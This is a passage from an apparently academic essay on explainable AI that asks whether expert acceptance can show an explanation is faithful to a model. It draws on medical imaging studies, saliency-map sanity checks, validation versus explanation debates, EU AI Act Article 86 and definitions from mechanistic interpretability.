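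A stronger objection is that agreement depends on the question. The same two radiologists in *MedTutor* had an α of 0.661 for textbook summaries, 0.493 for the relevance of research papers and 0.048 for the quality of multiple-choice questions. The raters of bird explanations agreed moderately about sparrows and considerably less about blackbirds. Written criteria probably help too, since the experts behind T-FIX reached a consensus on theirs. Experts do disagree when researchers ask for general impressions, but a better questionnaire could remove much of this disagreement. It would not help when nearly all the experts agree on the wrong explanation.

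### Does acceptance depend on the model?

In the invented X-ray example, nine out of ten radiologists accepted the opacity as the reason for the flag, although the hospital marker had the larger weight. If the two weights were swapped, the model would compute 0.7 × opacity + 0.2 × hospital marker. The image has both features, so its score would still be 0.9 and the model would still flag it. The radiologists would see the same image, score and two explanations, so they would have no reason to change their votes.

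The radiologists' nine-to-one vote for the opacity was badly wrong about the original model but is right about the new one, so it provides no evidence about which model they are looking at. An explanation program that always answered "the opacity" would win the vote for both models, while a program that described each model correctly would lose on the original. Researchers who chose between these programs by such votes would choose the first, even though its answer doesn't depend on the model.

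The swap is also a problem for anyone who says that expert acceptance is what makes an explanation good. On that view, both models have the same good explanation. But a patient with an opacity and no marker scores 0.2 on the original model and 0.7 on the new one, so only the new model flags her. An explanation that doesn't distinguish the two models is not much use to her doctor.

Weina Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, make a general case against judging explanations by their plausibility, meaning how convincing they are to people. Researchers often do this, either by asking people for their opinion or, with less effort, by marking the parts of an input that a person would point to and measuring how well the explanation overlaps with them. A review that Jin and colleagues cite covered 312 papers proposing new explanation methods.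 Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most popular of twelve criteria. For example, *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* measures the explainability of a classifier by how well its heat maps agree with a consensus of radiologists. The kappa was 0.85, slightly higher than the 0.82 between the radiologists themselves. This suggests that the heat maps look right to radiologists, but either of the two X-ray models could achieve that.

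Jin and colleagues take six reasons that people give for using plausibility and reject or qualify each of them:

- Plausible explanations are easier to understand. That may be so, but an explanation can be easy to understand without being convincing. Any radiologist can understand the claim that a model relied on a hospital's marker.
- They make the model more transparent. But the model influences the reader's judgement only through the explanation. Once the explanation is fixed, how convincing it seems depends on the reader's knowledge and reveals nothing more about the model.
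- They increase trust. They do for single decisions, but some plausible explanations accompany wrong decisions. Jin and colleagues call these misleading explanations, and argue that they can damage trust in the system as a whole.
- People judge each other's explanations by plausibility. Human answers make sense as the standard for a classifier that is supposed to imitate people, but an explanation is supposed to describe the model's decision, and models and people decide differently.
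- They show that the model has learned the features people use. Training a model to use such features may improve it. Choosing an explanation method because its output looks human leaves the model exactly as it was.
- They indicate that the prediction is correct. This would be useful if it were true, but researchers rarely do anything to make it true.

Jin and colleagues assume that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, so their case doesn't depend on explanation methods being bad. Suppose the X-ray model with the swapped weights flags a patient whose opacity is an old, harmless scar. "The opacity" is a faithful and plausible explanation of a wrong decision. A doctor who found such explanations equally convincing for right and wrong decisions could not use them to decide when to overrule the model. Together, she and the model would then struggle to do better than the better of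 the two alone. Jin and colleagues give two theorems on when such a team can outperform both of its members.

It seems a little unfair to blame plausibility in the scar example, since the doctor has heard the truth about the model, and a human colleague could have made the same mistake for the same reason. The better complaint is that if researchers favour methods that sound convincing, they will get convincing explanations for wrong decisions too. Jin and colleagues would still let researchers use plausibility as an intermediate step, provided they make explanations more plausible for good decisions and less plausible for bad ones.

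Some real methods partly ignore the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change. Maps from some methods did change, including simple gradients and Grad-CAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the upper layers were random, and still showed a clear outline of the object. In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. This network did no better than guessing on new images, but some methods still produced sensible-looking maps for it. Adebayo and colleagues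 compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

A person looking at one of these maps would see a bird's outline and reasonably think that the network had relied on the bird. Even a bird expert could not have found the fault by inspecting a single map. But the test has limits. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative, noisy maps pass it easily. They also found that a strong signal in the lower layers often survives when the upper layers are random, so even a good map should change only to a limited extent. A map that passes the test may therefore still be unfaithful, and a poor result needs careful interpretation.

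### How people respond to explanations of bad models

The swapped weights show that experts' votes *can* be independent of the model. Whether real experts behave like this is a question for experiments.

Some evidence comes from outside medicine. Jin and colleagues describe a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. Mohseni and colleagues describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people's estimates of a system's accuracy depended on whether its explanations made sense to them, regardless of its actual accuracy. Both support the third premise, although the first tested law students rather than judges and the second was not about experts.

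The best-known medical trial is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), published in *JAMA*. The researchers gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

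| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps were supposed to protect the clinicians from the biased models, but the difference of about two points was small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that the clinicians' decisions didn't depend much on what the maps showed about the model. It isn't evidence that they stuck to their own beliefs, because the biased predictions would then have done less damage.

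A study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, complicates the premise in the same way. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. The study didn't include explanations, but it suggests that experts sometimes defer to a machine against their own training, so prior belief alone can't explain what they accept. The third premise should probably be that acceptance depends both on what experts believe and on how much they trust the system, and only weakly on how the model works.

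Recent reviews add mixed evidence. Ud Din and colleagues, in their 2026 review, describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study of clinicians who received both correct and incorrect recommendations. With explanations, they did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. So explanations can help experts judge a model's advice, but a doctor can do that by using the explanation as a reminder of what to check in the patient, without finding out whether it describes the model. Firmer results may take a while, because only eight of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had a low risk of bias.

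Experts also reject some explanations. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers who interpret X-rays as part of their job disagreed with a system's heat maps 45.8% of the time and agreed perfectly 22.2% of the time. A radiographer may reject a map because it misdescribes the model, because the model relies on the wrong part of the X-ray, or because the radiographer has missed something. Someone has to experiment on the model to find out which.

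A more general reply to the third premise is that if most accurate models rely on proper medical evidence, an explanation that cites such evidence is more likely to be true than one that cites a hospital's marker, even if the expert knows nothing about the particular model. This is correct, and it makes plausibility weak evidence of faithfulness in ordinary cases. The reply fails for models that rely on shortcuts, and finding such models is one of the main reasons for wanting explanations.

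### Evidence that the field doesn't know

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists know of no way to do. They measured how often a model rated a patient from a given racial group as more likely to belong to it than a patient from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The results were 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

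The obvious explanations didn't account for this. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and the distribution of diseases and breast density each gave 0.61. The models even worked on X-rays filtered to keep only the finest detail, which people could no longer recognise as X-rays.

If someone found the pattern and described it accurately, a panel of radiologists would have no grounds for accepting the description, since it matches nothing they have learned. They would probably prefer a false one that mentioned bone density. Biologists would have the same problem with a model that predicted a disease from a cluster of proteins that none of them had connected with it. Experts judging alone would therefore tend to reject explanations that contain discoveries. They could also miss a serious fault, such as a diagnostic model using the same unknown pattern to treat racial groups differently.

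One objection is that the unknown evidence might not be medical. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take and process the images. An imaging physicist might recognise this where a radiologist would not, so part of the problem may be a poor choice of experts. But the people running the panel can't know which experts to invite until they know what the model is using.

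*Deep-learning analysis suggests a facial image signal associated with low muscle mass* describes another possible case. The researchers asked 14 clinicians and medical students to judge from 51 face photographs whether each patient had low muscle mass. Their median balanced accuracy was 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. If a model does use a real sign in the face, these raters could not see it. The researchers warn that the task was artificial and that the result neither measures clinical skill nor validates the models.

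The best reply to the fourth premise is that experts can learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked for concepts in its network by comparing the lines of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. A concept, in this sense, is a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two. The search produced far too many to show to anyone, so the researchers filtered them before any human saw them:

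- For novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games could. If not, they dropped it as something people probably knew already.
- For teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this version learned more than it did from unrelated positions.

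The teachability test removed most of the candidate concepts. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, by roughly 6 to 42 percentage points. Four players is a very small sample. There was also no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to this type of puzzle.

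The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Experts often can't recognise unfamiliar evidence at first, but they may be able to learn to. The chess study still doesn't justify using expert acceptance as the only test, because a computer program, rather than the grandmasters, chose the concepts by showing that it could learn from them. The grandmasters also had good reason to study moves that looked strange, because AlphaZero wins its games. In medicine, the equivalent of a game's result is a patient's outcome, which may take years to arrive and may have many causes.

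### Blinding, larger panels and false explanations

A supporter of expert judgement could accept much of this evidence and propose better procedures, such as blinding. This means hiding information that could bias the judges, like which method produced an explanation or whether the researchers invented it. The skin-cancer audit used blinding, and it does prevent favouritism. But the radiologists in the invented example don't favour either method. They vote for the opacity because they know what pneumonia looks like, and blinding can't remove that knowledge.

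Larger panels do help with disagreement, which is a good answer to the second premise. Hicks and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently raters distinguish between cases, of 0.067 for a single rater and 0.794 for the average of all 54. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is about 0.79 for 54 raters and *r* = 0.067. Another panel of the same size would therefore probably produce similar averages, even though any two of its members would often disagree.

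Averaging doesn't solve the third problem, because it removes individual quirks but keeps whatever the raters have in common. If each radiologist independently has a 60% chance of choosing the true explanation, a majority of 101 radiologists will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared belief about pneumonia lowers each one's chance to 40%, a majority of 11 will be right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. In the study of faces, pooling the votes of all 14 raters gave a balanced accuracy of 0.41, compared with a median of 0.49 for individuals. With 51 photographs, the drop could easily be chance, but pooling didn't improve accuracy.

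The most promising fix is to mix in false explanations and see whether the experts notice. Shymanski and colleagues included a mild version of this in their chess study. Some learners got "placebic" explanations, which say nothing new, such as that the recommended move is the most advantageous. Others got informative ones, such as that the move forks the king and rook (attacks both at once). A method that can't beat empty explanations hasn't achieved much, and comparing it with them is fairer than comparing it with no explanation.

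*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a harsher version with clinicians. In ten cases, the researchers falsified the explanation by shuffling how much each of the patient's features supposedly contributed to the recommended insulin dose. Without being told this, the clinicians chose a dose on their own, again after seeing the AI's dose, and again after seeing the false explanation as well. The researchers could therefore see whether the explanation changed the clinicians' decisions and confidence without asking for their opinion of it.

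But experts had reviewed the shuffled explanations to make sure none of them matched a rare but plausible clinical situation, so the false explanations were also medically implausible. A clinician could reject them all using only her knowledge of diabetes and still accept "the opacity" as the explanation of a model that relies on the marker. A proper control for the third premise needs explanations that are plausible *and* false. To make those, researchers have to know how the model works, for instance because they built the fault into it, as Jabbour and colleagues did. They can then test the experts without relying on the experts' opinions, so expert acceptance is no longer the only test.

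### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows that expert judgement shouldn't be the sole test of whether an explanation describes a model. It rests mainly on the third premise, with the amendment about trust. Experts can resolve some of their disagreements and learn unfamiliar evidence, but a panel can't find out which weights are in the formula by agreeing or by learning more about pneumonia. The argument doesn't show that the explanations are false. An explanation that ten radiologists accept may be accurate, as it is for the model with the swapped weights, but their acceptance is a poor reason to think so.

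The argument doesn't rule out all use of experts. Its first premise applies only where there is no other test, and the skin-cancer audit had one. The premise also doesn't apply to questions about the subject itself, where researchers need to know what experts believe. Researchers who want to use a panel for more than this could first try it on pairs of models with known formulas, such as the two X-ray models, and let the experts run each model on images they choose. One X-ray with an opacity and no marker would be enough to tell the models apart. If the experts' votes then changed when the models' weights did, the panel's opinion of an unknown model would deserve some trust.

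## Giving up on explanation

If experts' acceptance can't show whether an explanation describes a model, researchers who have relied on it need another approach. On one view, they must either stop asking for explanations and judge models by their results, or define a good explanation without experts. The first option has a precedent in medicine, where doctors have prescribed lithium for half a century without knowing exactly why it works, and few people think they should have waited for an explanation.

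### Are there only two options?

A third option is to keep experts as one check among several, as some practitioners already do. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they used explanation methods. To evaluate the explanations, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% used sanity checks, 35.3% used quantitative metrics and 11.8% ran user studies, while 23.5% either didn't evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. These percentages total more than 100%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one answer.

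Whether this avoids the problem depends on how researchers handle disagreement between the checks. In the invented X-ray example, the radiologists accept "the opacity" as the reason for the flag, but an experiment on the model points to the hospital marker. If researchers average the two results, the radiologists' approval can make up for the explanation's failure in the experiment. If they require an explanation to pass both checks, they correctly reject "the opacity", but they also reject the true explanation, "the marker", because the radiologists voted it down.

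A better arrangement, roughly that of the skin-cancer audit, is to determine by experiment what the model relied on and ask experts only whether relying on it makes medical sense. But this is still the second option, defining explanations without experts, because an expert-free test determines whether the explanation is true and experts have a separate job. The choice between the two options is therefore exhaustive only if it concerns how to decide whether an explanation is true, rather than whether experts take part at all.

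Another way out is to use a model so simple that people can read it, like the formula in the X-ray example. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, call this the intrinsic paradigm. Its supporters believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained. Madsen and colleagues object that designers often make only part of such a model readable. For example, some networks answer a question by running a sequence of steps with clear names, such as "filter" and "find the largest number", but each step is a neural network that may not do what its name suggests. Many companies also lack the staff to build custom models, so they buy general-purpose ones. A readable model is still the best choice where it is accurate enough, but for all other models, the choice remains between having domain experts judge explanations and defining explanations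 without them.

### Too complex, too dull or too personal

Suppose a bank's model recommends lending a customer at most $14,200. A demanding definition of an explanation would require the bank to say how the inputs and their interactions produced that figure, what would have changed it, and how confident the model is and why. If the model has hundreds of billions of parameters and draws on decades of the customer's transactions, a full explanation might take years to understand. Physics has the same problem: someone who asks why physicists believe in the Higgs boson will get either a simple answer that explains little or a full one that takes a doctorate to understand. Most people trust physics without understanding the full explanation, because its results work.

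This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a large model, but a less persuasive one against asking for a short, true statement about it. In the example by Wachter and colleagues, the refused loan applicant learned that the bank would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000. That statement is true or false however many parameters the model has. The complexity still matters, because thousands of other combinations of changes might also have got her the loan, and she can infer little about the next applicant from one of them.

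Some problems are ones people could understand but find too dull to try. A model might flag a $340 cash withdrawal on a Monday as probable fraud, when it would have let through $320, or the same amount on a Tuesday. Finding out why could take a person two weeks of studying the statistics of card transactions, which most customers wouldn't want to do. But a bank that keeps blocking honest customers has a good reason to pay someone to do it, and what that person learns may apply to other kinds of fraud.

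People also differ in what they accept as an explanation. To explain why a vaccine is safe, a program could write a thousand pages on trials and statistics, or it could make a video in which a priest and a handsome doctor recommend the vaccine. The video would probably convince more people, so if the aim is to satisfy the audience, the program should make the video. But convincing fewer people doesn't make the thousand pages a worse explanation, which seems to me a reason to stop judging explanations by whether they satisfy the audience.

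The last reason for giving up on explanation is practical. Even an explanation that everyone accepts may not help anyone collect better data or remove a bias. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly agree, arguing that explanations rarely influence real work. Yet 44.1% of the people they surveyed said that explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. The respondents had chosen to use these methods, so their answers probably overstate the benefits, but they are still evidence against the claim that the methods are useless.

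### Two protein clusters

A thought experiment makes the case for stopping more precise. A program looks for cancerous cells in microscope images of tissue, using two clusters of protein. Cluster A has an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.99, and cluster B has an AUC of 0.989. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous cell scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both clusters appear in almost every cancerous cell that the program detects. But B is big, black and ugly, while A looks harmless even to the most skilled oncologist.

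An explanation method attributes 51% of the program's decision to A and 49% to B. An oncologist says B should count for more. The developers could adjust the program to suit her, but that would make it very slightly worse.

It is possible to estimate how much worse. If each cluster is simply present or absent, then

AUC = (1 + *s* − *f*) / 2

where *s* is the share of cancerous cells that contain the cluster and *f* is the share of healthy cells that do. Because A and B nearly always occur together in cancerous cells, *s* is about the same for both. The gap of 0.001 in AUC therefore means that *f* is about 0.002 higher for B. A program that used only B would raise about two more false alarms per 1,000 healthy cells and miss hardly any more cancers. Shifting some weight from A to B should cost no more than that.

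The intended lesson is that if you wouldn't give up even this much accuracy to please an oncologist, you shouldn't give up an unknown amount for explainability in general. Developers have limited time and computing power, so working on explanations leaves less of both for improving accuracy.

One reply is that the better program is already explained. Its developers can show which clusters it uses and that A is a slightly better sign of cancer than B. The oncologist understands this and merely dislikes it. A patient who wanted the best treatment would presumably tell the developers to ignore the oncologist.

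I think this reply is right. The oncologist could object to the 51% only because someone had given her an explanation, and nothing in the story suggests that the explanation was false. The harm came from letting her taste overrule it. This is a reason to take the final judgement away from experts, which supports defining explanations without them at least as well as it supports giving up on explanation.

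The point about limited time is separate, and it depends on how much explanations reduce accuracy. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies used any explanation method. Those that did had slightly better average scores for outlining tumours (0.916 against 0.891, where 1 is a perfect match), but the difference could easily be chance. Most of them used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from a finished model and so can't make the model less accurate. The comparison is therefore little help in judging how much accuracy is lost when a simple model replaces a complex one, where a loss is more likely.

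The oncologist could also be right for a reason that the AUC doesn't capture. In the thought experiment, the developers measured it by cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts and testing on each part after training on the others. If all the images come from one laboratory, and A is partly an effect of how that laboratory stains its slides, A will do well on every part but fail on slides from other laboratories. Her suspicion of A wouldn't prove this, but it would be a good reason to test the program on another laboratory's slides before ignoring her.

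### Must people be able to understand a model?

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) gives a more ambitious defence of giving up on explanation. He argues that wanting to understand AI in human terms reflects a bias towards our own kind of mind. We don't expect to teach calculus to a cat, he reasons, so we shouldn't expect a much more capable machine to be able to teach us everything it has learned.

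Schwartz's main example is the top quark, an unstable particle that physicists identify from the particles it decays into. The traditional method uses theory to decide what to look for, such as signs of a W boson (another particle) among the decay products. A neural network trained on simulated data, with no theory built in, does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few familiar quantities from the network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks this extra performance is the reason to use the network, and that an explanation in human terms leaves it out. He expects the gap to grow. Physicists value symmetry and good notation partly because they help humans think about the world, and a machine may use concepts that no human could grasp.

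In *On interpretability in AI*, Golubeva (2022) disagrees with nearly all of this. Schwartz supports his forecast by comparing the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses in animal brains. Golubeva doubts that a parameter and a synapse are comparable units, and points out that a model's abilities also depend on its training data. She also thinks he ignores how people use AI today. In her example, a model that classified X-rays well for one laboratory did badly on images from another. Researchers removed parts of the input to see what changed, and found that the model relied largely on laboratory markers at the edges of the images. Even after they corrected this, its performance varied with the image size, the scanner, and the patient's age and ethnicity.

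Golubeva says we should expect machines to explain themselves to us because we build them, so we can engineer them to do what we need. This argument is much weaker than her X-ray example. Engineers build the training program, but the training program sets the parameters, and building something doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it. In the X-ray example, poor results at the second laboratory showed that something was wrong, but finding out what required investigating the model.

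Schwartz's argument works best where someone can check the answers. In a simulation, physicists know which particles are top quarks, so they can measure the network's success without understanding it. But a network trained on simulated collisions could learn quirks of the simulation that real collisions don't share, and testing it on more simulated data wouldn't reveal this. Even if Schwartz is right that some of what a network does will always be beyond us, a short statement about the rest, such as "it relies on the marker", can still be intelligible and important, and Golubeva's case requires only that.

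### The medical case for validation

In medicine, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a more cautious version of the argument. It reviews the failures of explanation methods in decisions about individual patients. In the absence of suitable methods, it recommends rigorous internal and external validation, which means testing a model both on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. It presents this as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and warns against requiring explainability before a model can be used in the clinic.

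The condition about suitable methods leaves room for better ones, but it probably still holds. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes current methods as unstable, inconsistent with each other and insufficiently validated in clinics. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that many of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved are black boxes, meaning models whose workings people can't follow. If a regulator required explanations for these devices, manufacturers would have to add them after the fact, and such explanations are the most open to doubt.

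The history of medicine is the best evidence for this position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, while some treatments with convincing explanations did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking out more tissue would prevent the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Researchers also hoped that beta-carotene would prevent lung cancer in people at high risk, but in a trial, those who took it had more lung cancer and higher mortality. It makes sense to ask structural engineers to explain why a bridge will stand, because they understand the causes well, but when people understand the causes poorly, a good trial is often more reliable than even a well-reasoned explanation.

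*The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument because it would hold AI models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. If doctors may use a drug that works for unknown reasons, they may also use a model that does.

However, models differ from drugs in important ways. A drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, but a model's input changes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing models instead with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because someone has to know how they fail. They also point out that a lack of understanding is not desirable, even with drugs.

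Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when to trust a model that nobody can follow. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a model's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy, the evidence of reliability would come from four sources:

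- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplification
- the record of successes and failures of similar programs
- expert knowledge, including experts' judgements and evaluations

They also argue that explanation methods don't remove opacity. A heat map comes from a second program, and a doctor who can't follow the first program usually can't follow the second. To trust the map, the doctor would then need an explanation of the program that drew it, and so on. This is a fair objection to trusting a heat map just because it looks informative, but a doctor can still test the map by covering what it highlights and running the model again.

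Durán and Jongsma call abandoning explanation "untenable and undesirable", though people sometimes cite them as if they supported it. They describe transparency as necessary, but not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere in the paper that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. Their theory also keeps experts as one of four sources of evidence, so it is closer to the third option than to giving up on explanation.

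They don't think reliability settles what a doctor should do, either. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

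### What testing misses

Without explanations, developers and hospitals would rely on tests using data held out from training, on clinical trials, and on monitoring after release. A sensible regulator would also approve a model only for the tasks on which it had performed well, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. These measures are worthwhile whether or not anyone explains the model, which is why Cinà and colleagues call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. But testing alone could leave some problems unnoticed.

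The invented X-ray model shows how a held-out test can go wrong. Suppose the test set has 1,000 images, and 220 of them come from the hospital with the marker. That hospital treats very sick patients, so 180 of its 220 images show pneumonia, compared with 20 of the other 780. The model flags every image with the marker and no others. Suppose the hospital then sells the model to a clinic whose images have no marker and where 5% of patients have pneumonia.

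| | Pneumonia cases flagged | Other patients flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 180 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 94% |
| New clinic | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% |

The model is useless at the clinic because it never flags anyone, yet its accuracy goes up. A competent evaluator would notice the zero in the first column, and external validation would have caught the problem before the sale, so this particular failure is a reason to test models better.

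Testing alone wouldn't catch every shortcut. A classifier for collapsed lungs that relies on chest drains would do well at almost any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need it. Testing would reveal this only if someone separated the patients with drains from those without, and they would have to suspect the drains already to do that. An explanation that pointed to the drain could raise that suspicion.

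Trials and monitoring have limitations too. Cinà and colleagues note that trials often use unrepresentative patients, are expensive and go out of date quickly. They suggest that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. In their 2022 preprint, they claimed that the vast majority of models are already discarded at this stage, but in the published version they make the safer claim that this may happen. Monitoring requires someone to find out what happened to each patient. If the model doesn't flag a patient and the doctor sends her home, the hospital may never learn that she had pneumonia.

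Madsen and colleagues make a more general version of this point about measures of bias. They ask whether we would still need to explain models if we could make them accurate, unbiased and fair enough. They answer that measures of bias cover only attributes that someone has already chosen. To measure bias against women, for example, a company needs to know which applicants are women, and the law often restricts collecting such data. Without that data, an explanation of a hiring model could still show that the word "woman" in the name of a chess club affected the recommendation, which would give the company a reason to investigate.

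Other biases involve attributes that nobody would think to list. Madsen and colleagues cite investigations by Fuller and colleagues into automated hiring. One hospital needed people to type patient data into a computer but accepted only candidates with programming experience. In another case, the system rejected applicants for a clerk's job who didn't mention floor-buffing. No standard measure of fairness covers floor-buffing experience. Once someone knows about the problem, though, they can easily count the applicants it affected and add a test for it.

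These examples show that measurement misses things, but they don't show that explanations of models would have found them. Human investigators found them. Madsen and colleagues also argue that neither readable models nor explanations added afterwards have had much success so far, so they call for new approaches. Explanations can also miss things, as when an audit reports only the differences that two dermatologists happened to notice. The argument does establish that tests of known failures aren't enough, which is a good reason to keep looking for explanations, provided that someone can check whether they are true.

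### What Article 86 requires

Some organisations can't legally give up on explanation. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Exceptions include systems that manage critical infrastructure.

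A bank in the EU therefore couldn't answer a refused applicant just by saying that its model had done well in tests. But the article doesn't specify how much more the bank would have to say. It doesn't explicitly require the bank to explain how the model works internally, and it sets no test of whether the explanation is faithful. The US rule on credit refusals is stricter here, since it requires accurate reasons. It is also less clear when an applicant can first rely on Article 86, because EU legislators have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

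Article 86 has less effect in medicine, where the case for giving up on explanation is strongest. It applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those that prioritise emergency patients. But most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover that category. Under Article 86 alone, a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier could probably rely on validation without explaining why the model flagged a patient, though it may still owe an explanation under data-protection law or the rules on informed consent.

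## Defining a good explanation without experts

A bank that owes a customer an explanation under Article 86 and a hospital that wants to know why its classifier flagged a healthy patient both need a way to tell a true explanation from a false one. An expert-free definition would let anyone with access to the model test an explanation without asking a loan officer or a radiologist for an opinion.

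A definition that doesn't rely on experts must first specify which question the explanation answers. Someone who asks why a model flagged an X-ray may want to know what raised the score, what made the difference between a flag and no flag, or how the model calculates scores in general. A correct answer to one of these questions can be wrong as an answer to another. The definition also needs a test that gives the same result no matter who runs it on the same model. An explanation must be able to fail that test. For example, "The model weighed up the relevant features" fits every classifier and every image, so no experiment could count against it.

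### Explanations of what is in the model

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation in this field as valid if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, not the software around it. A language model, for example, only returns probabilities for the next piece of text. A chatbot adds a rule for choosing among the possible pieces, and perhaps a web search and other tools. Someone who explains a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out is explaining the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this condition has a drawback, because people mostly deal with systems. If a hospital's software crops the lungs out of an X-ray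 before the network receives it, a model-level explanation will not include the fault.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist, which here means the model's parts and internal states. An epistemic explanation instead aims to make something understandable or predictable to the reader, and may use convenient fictions to do so. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen. This explanation puts causes and effects in the right order, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. The ontic condition matters for the argument about experts because it makes the quality of an explanation depend on what is in the model, regardless of whether it convinces the reader.

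A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more and move further apart. The statement that all metals expand when heated is also true, but it gives a general law and leaves out the steps. A correlation explains even less. Ice cream sales are higher on days with shark attacks, but neither causes the other.

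Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't discuss falsifiability separately, but an explanation is usually called falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false.

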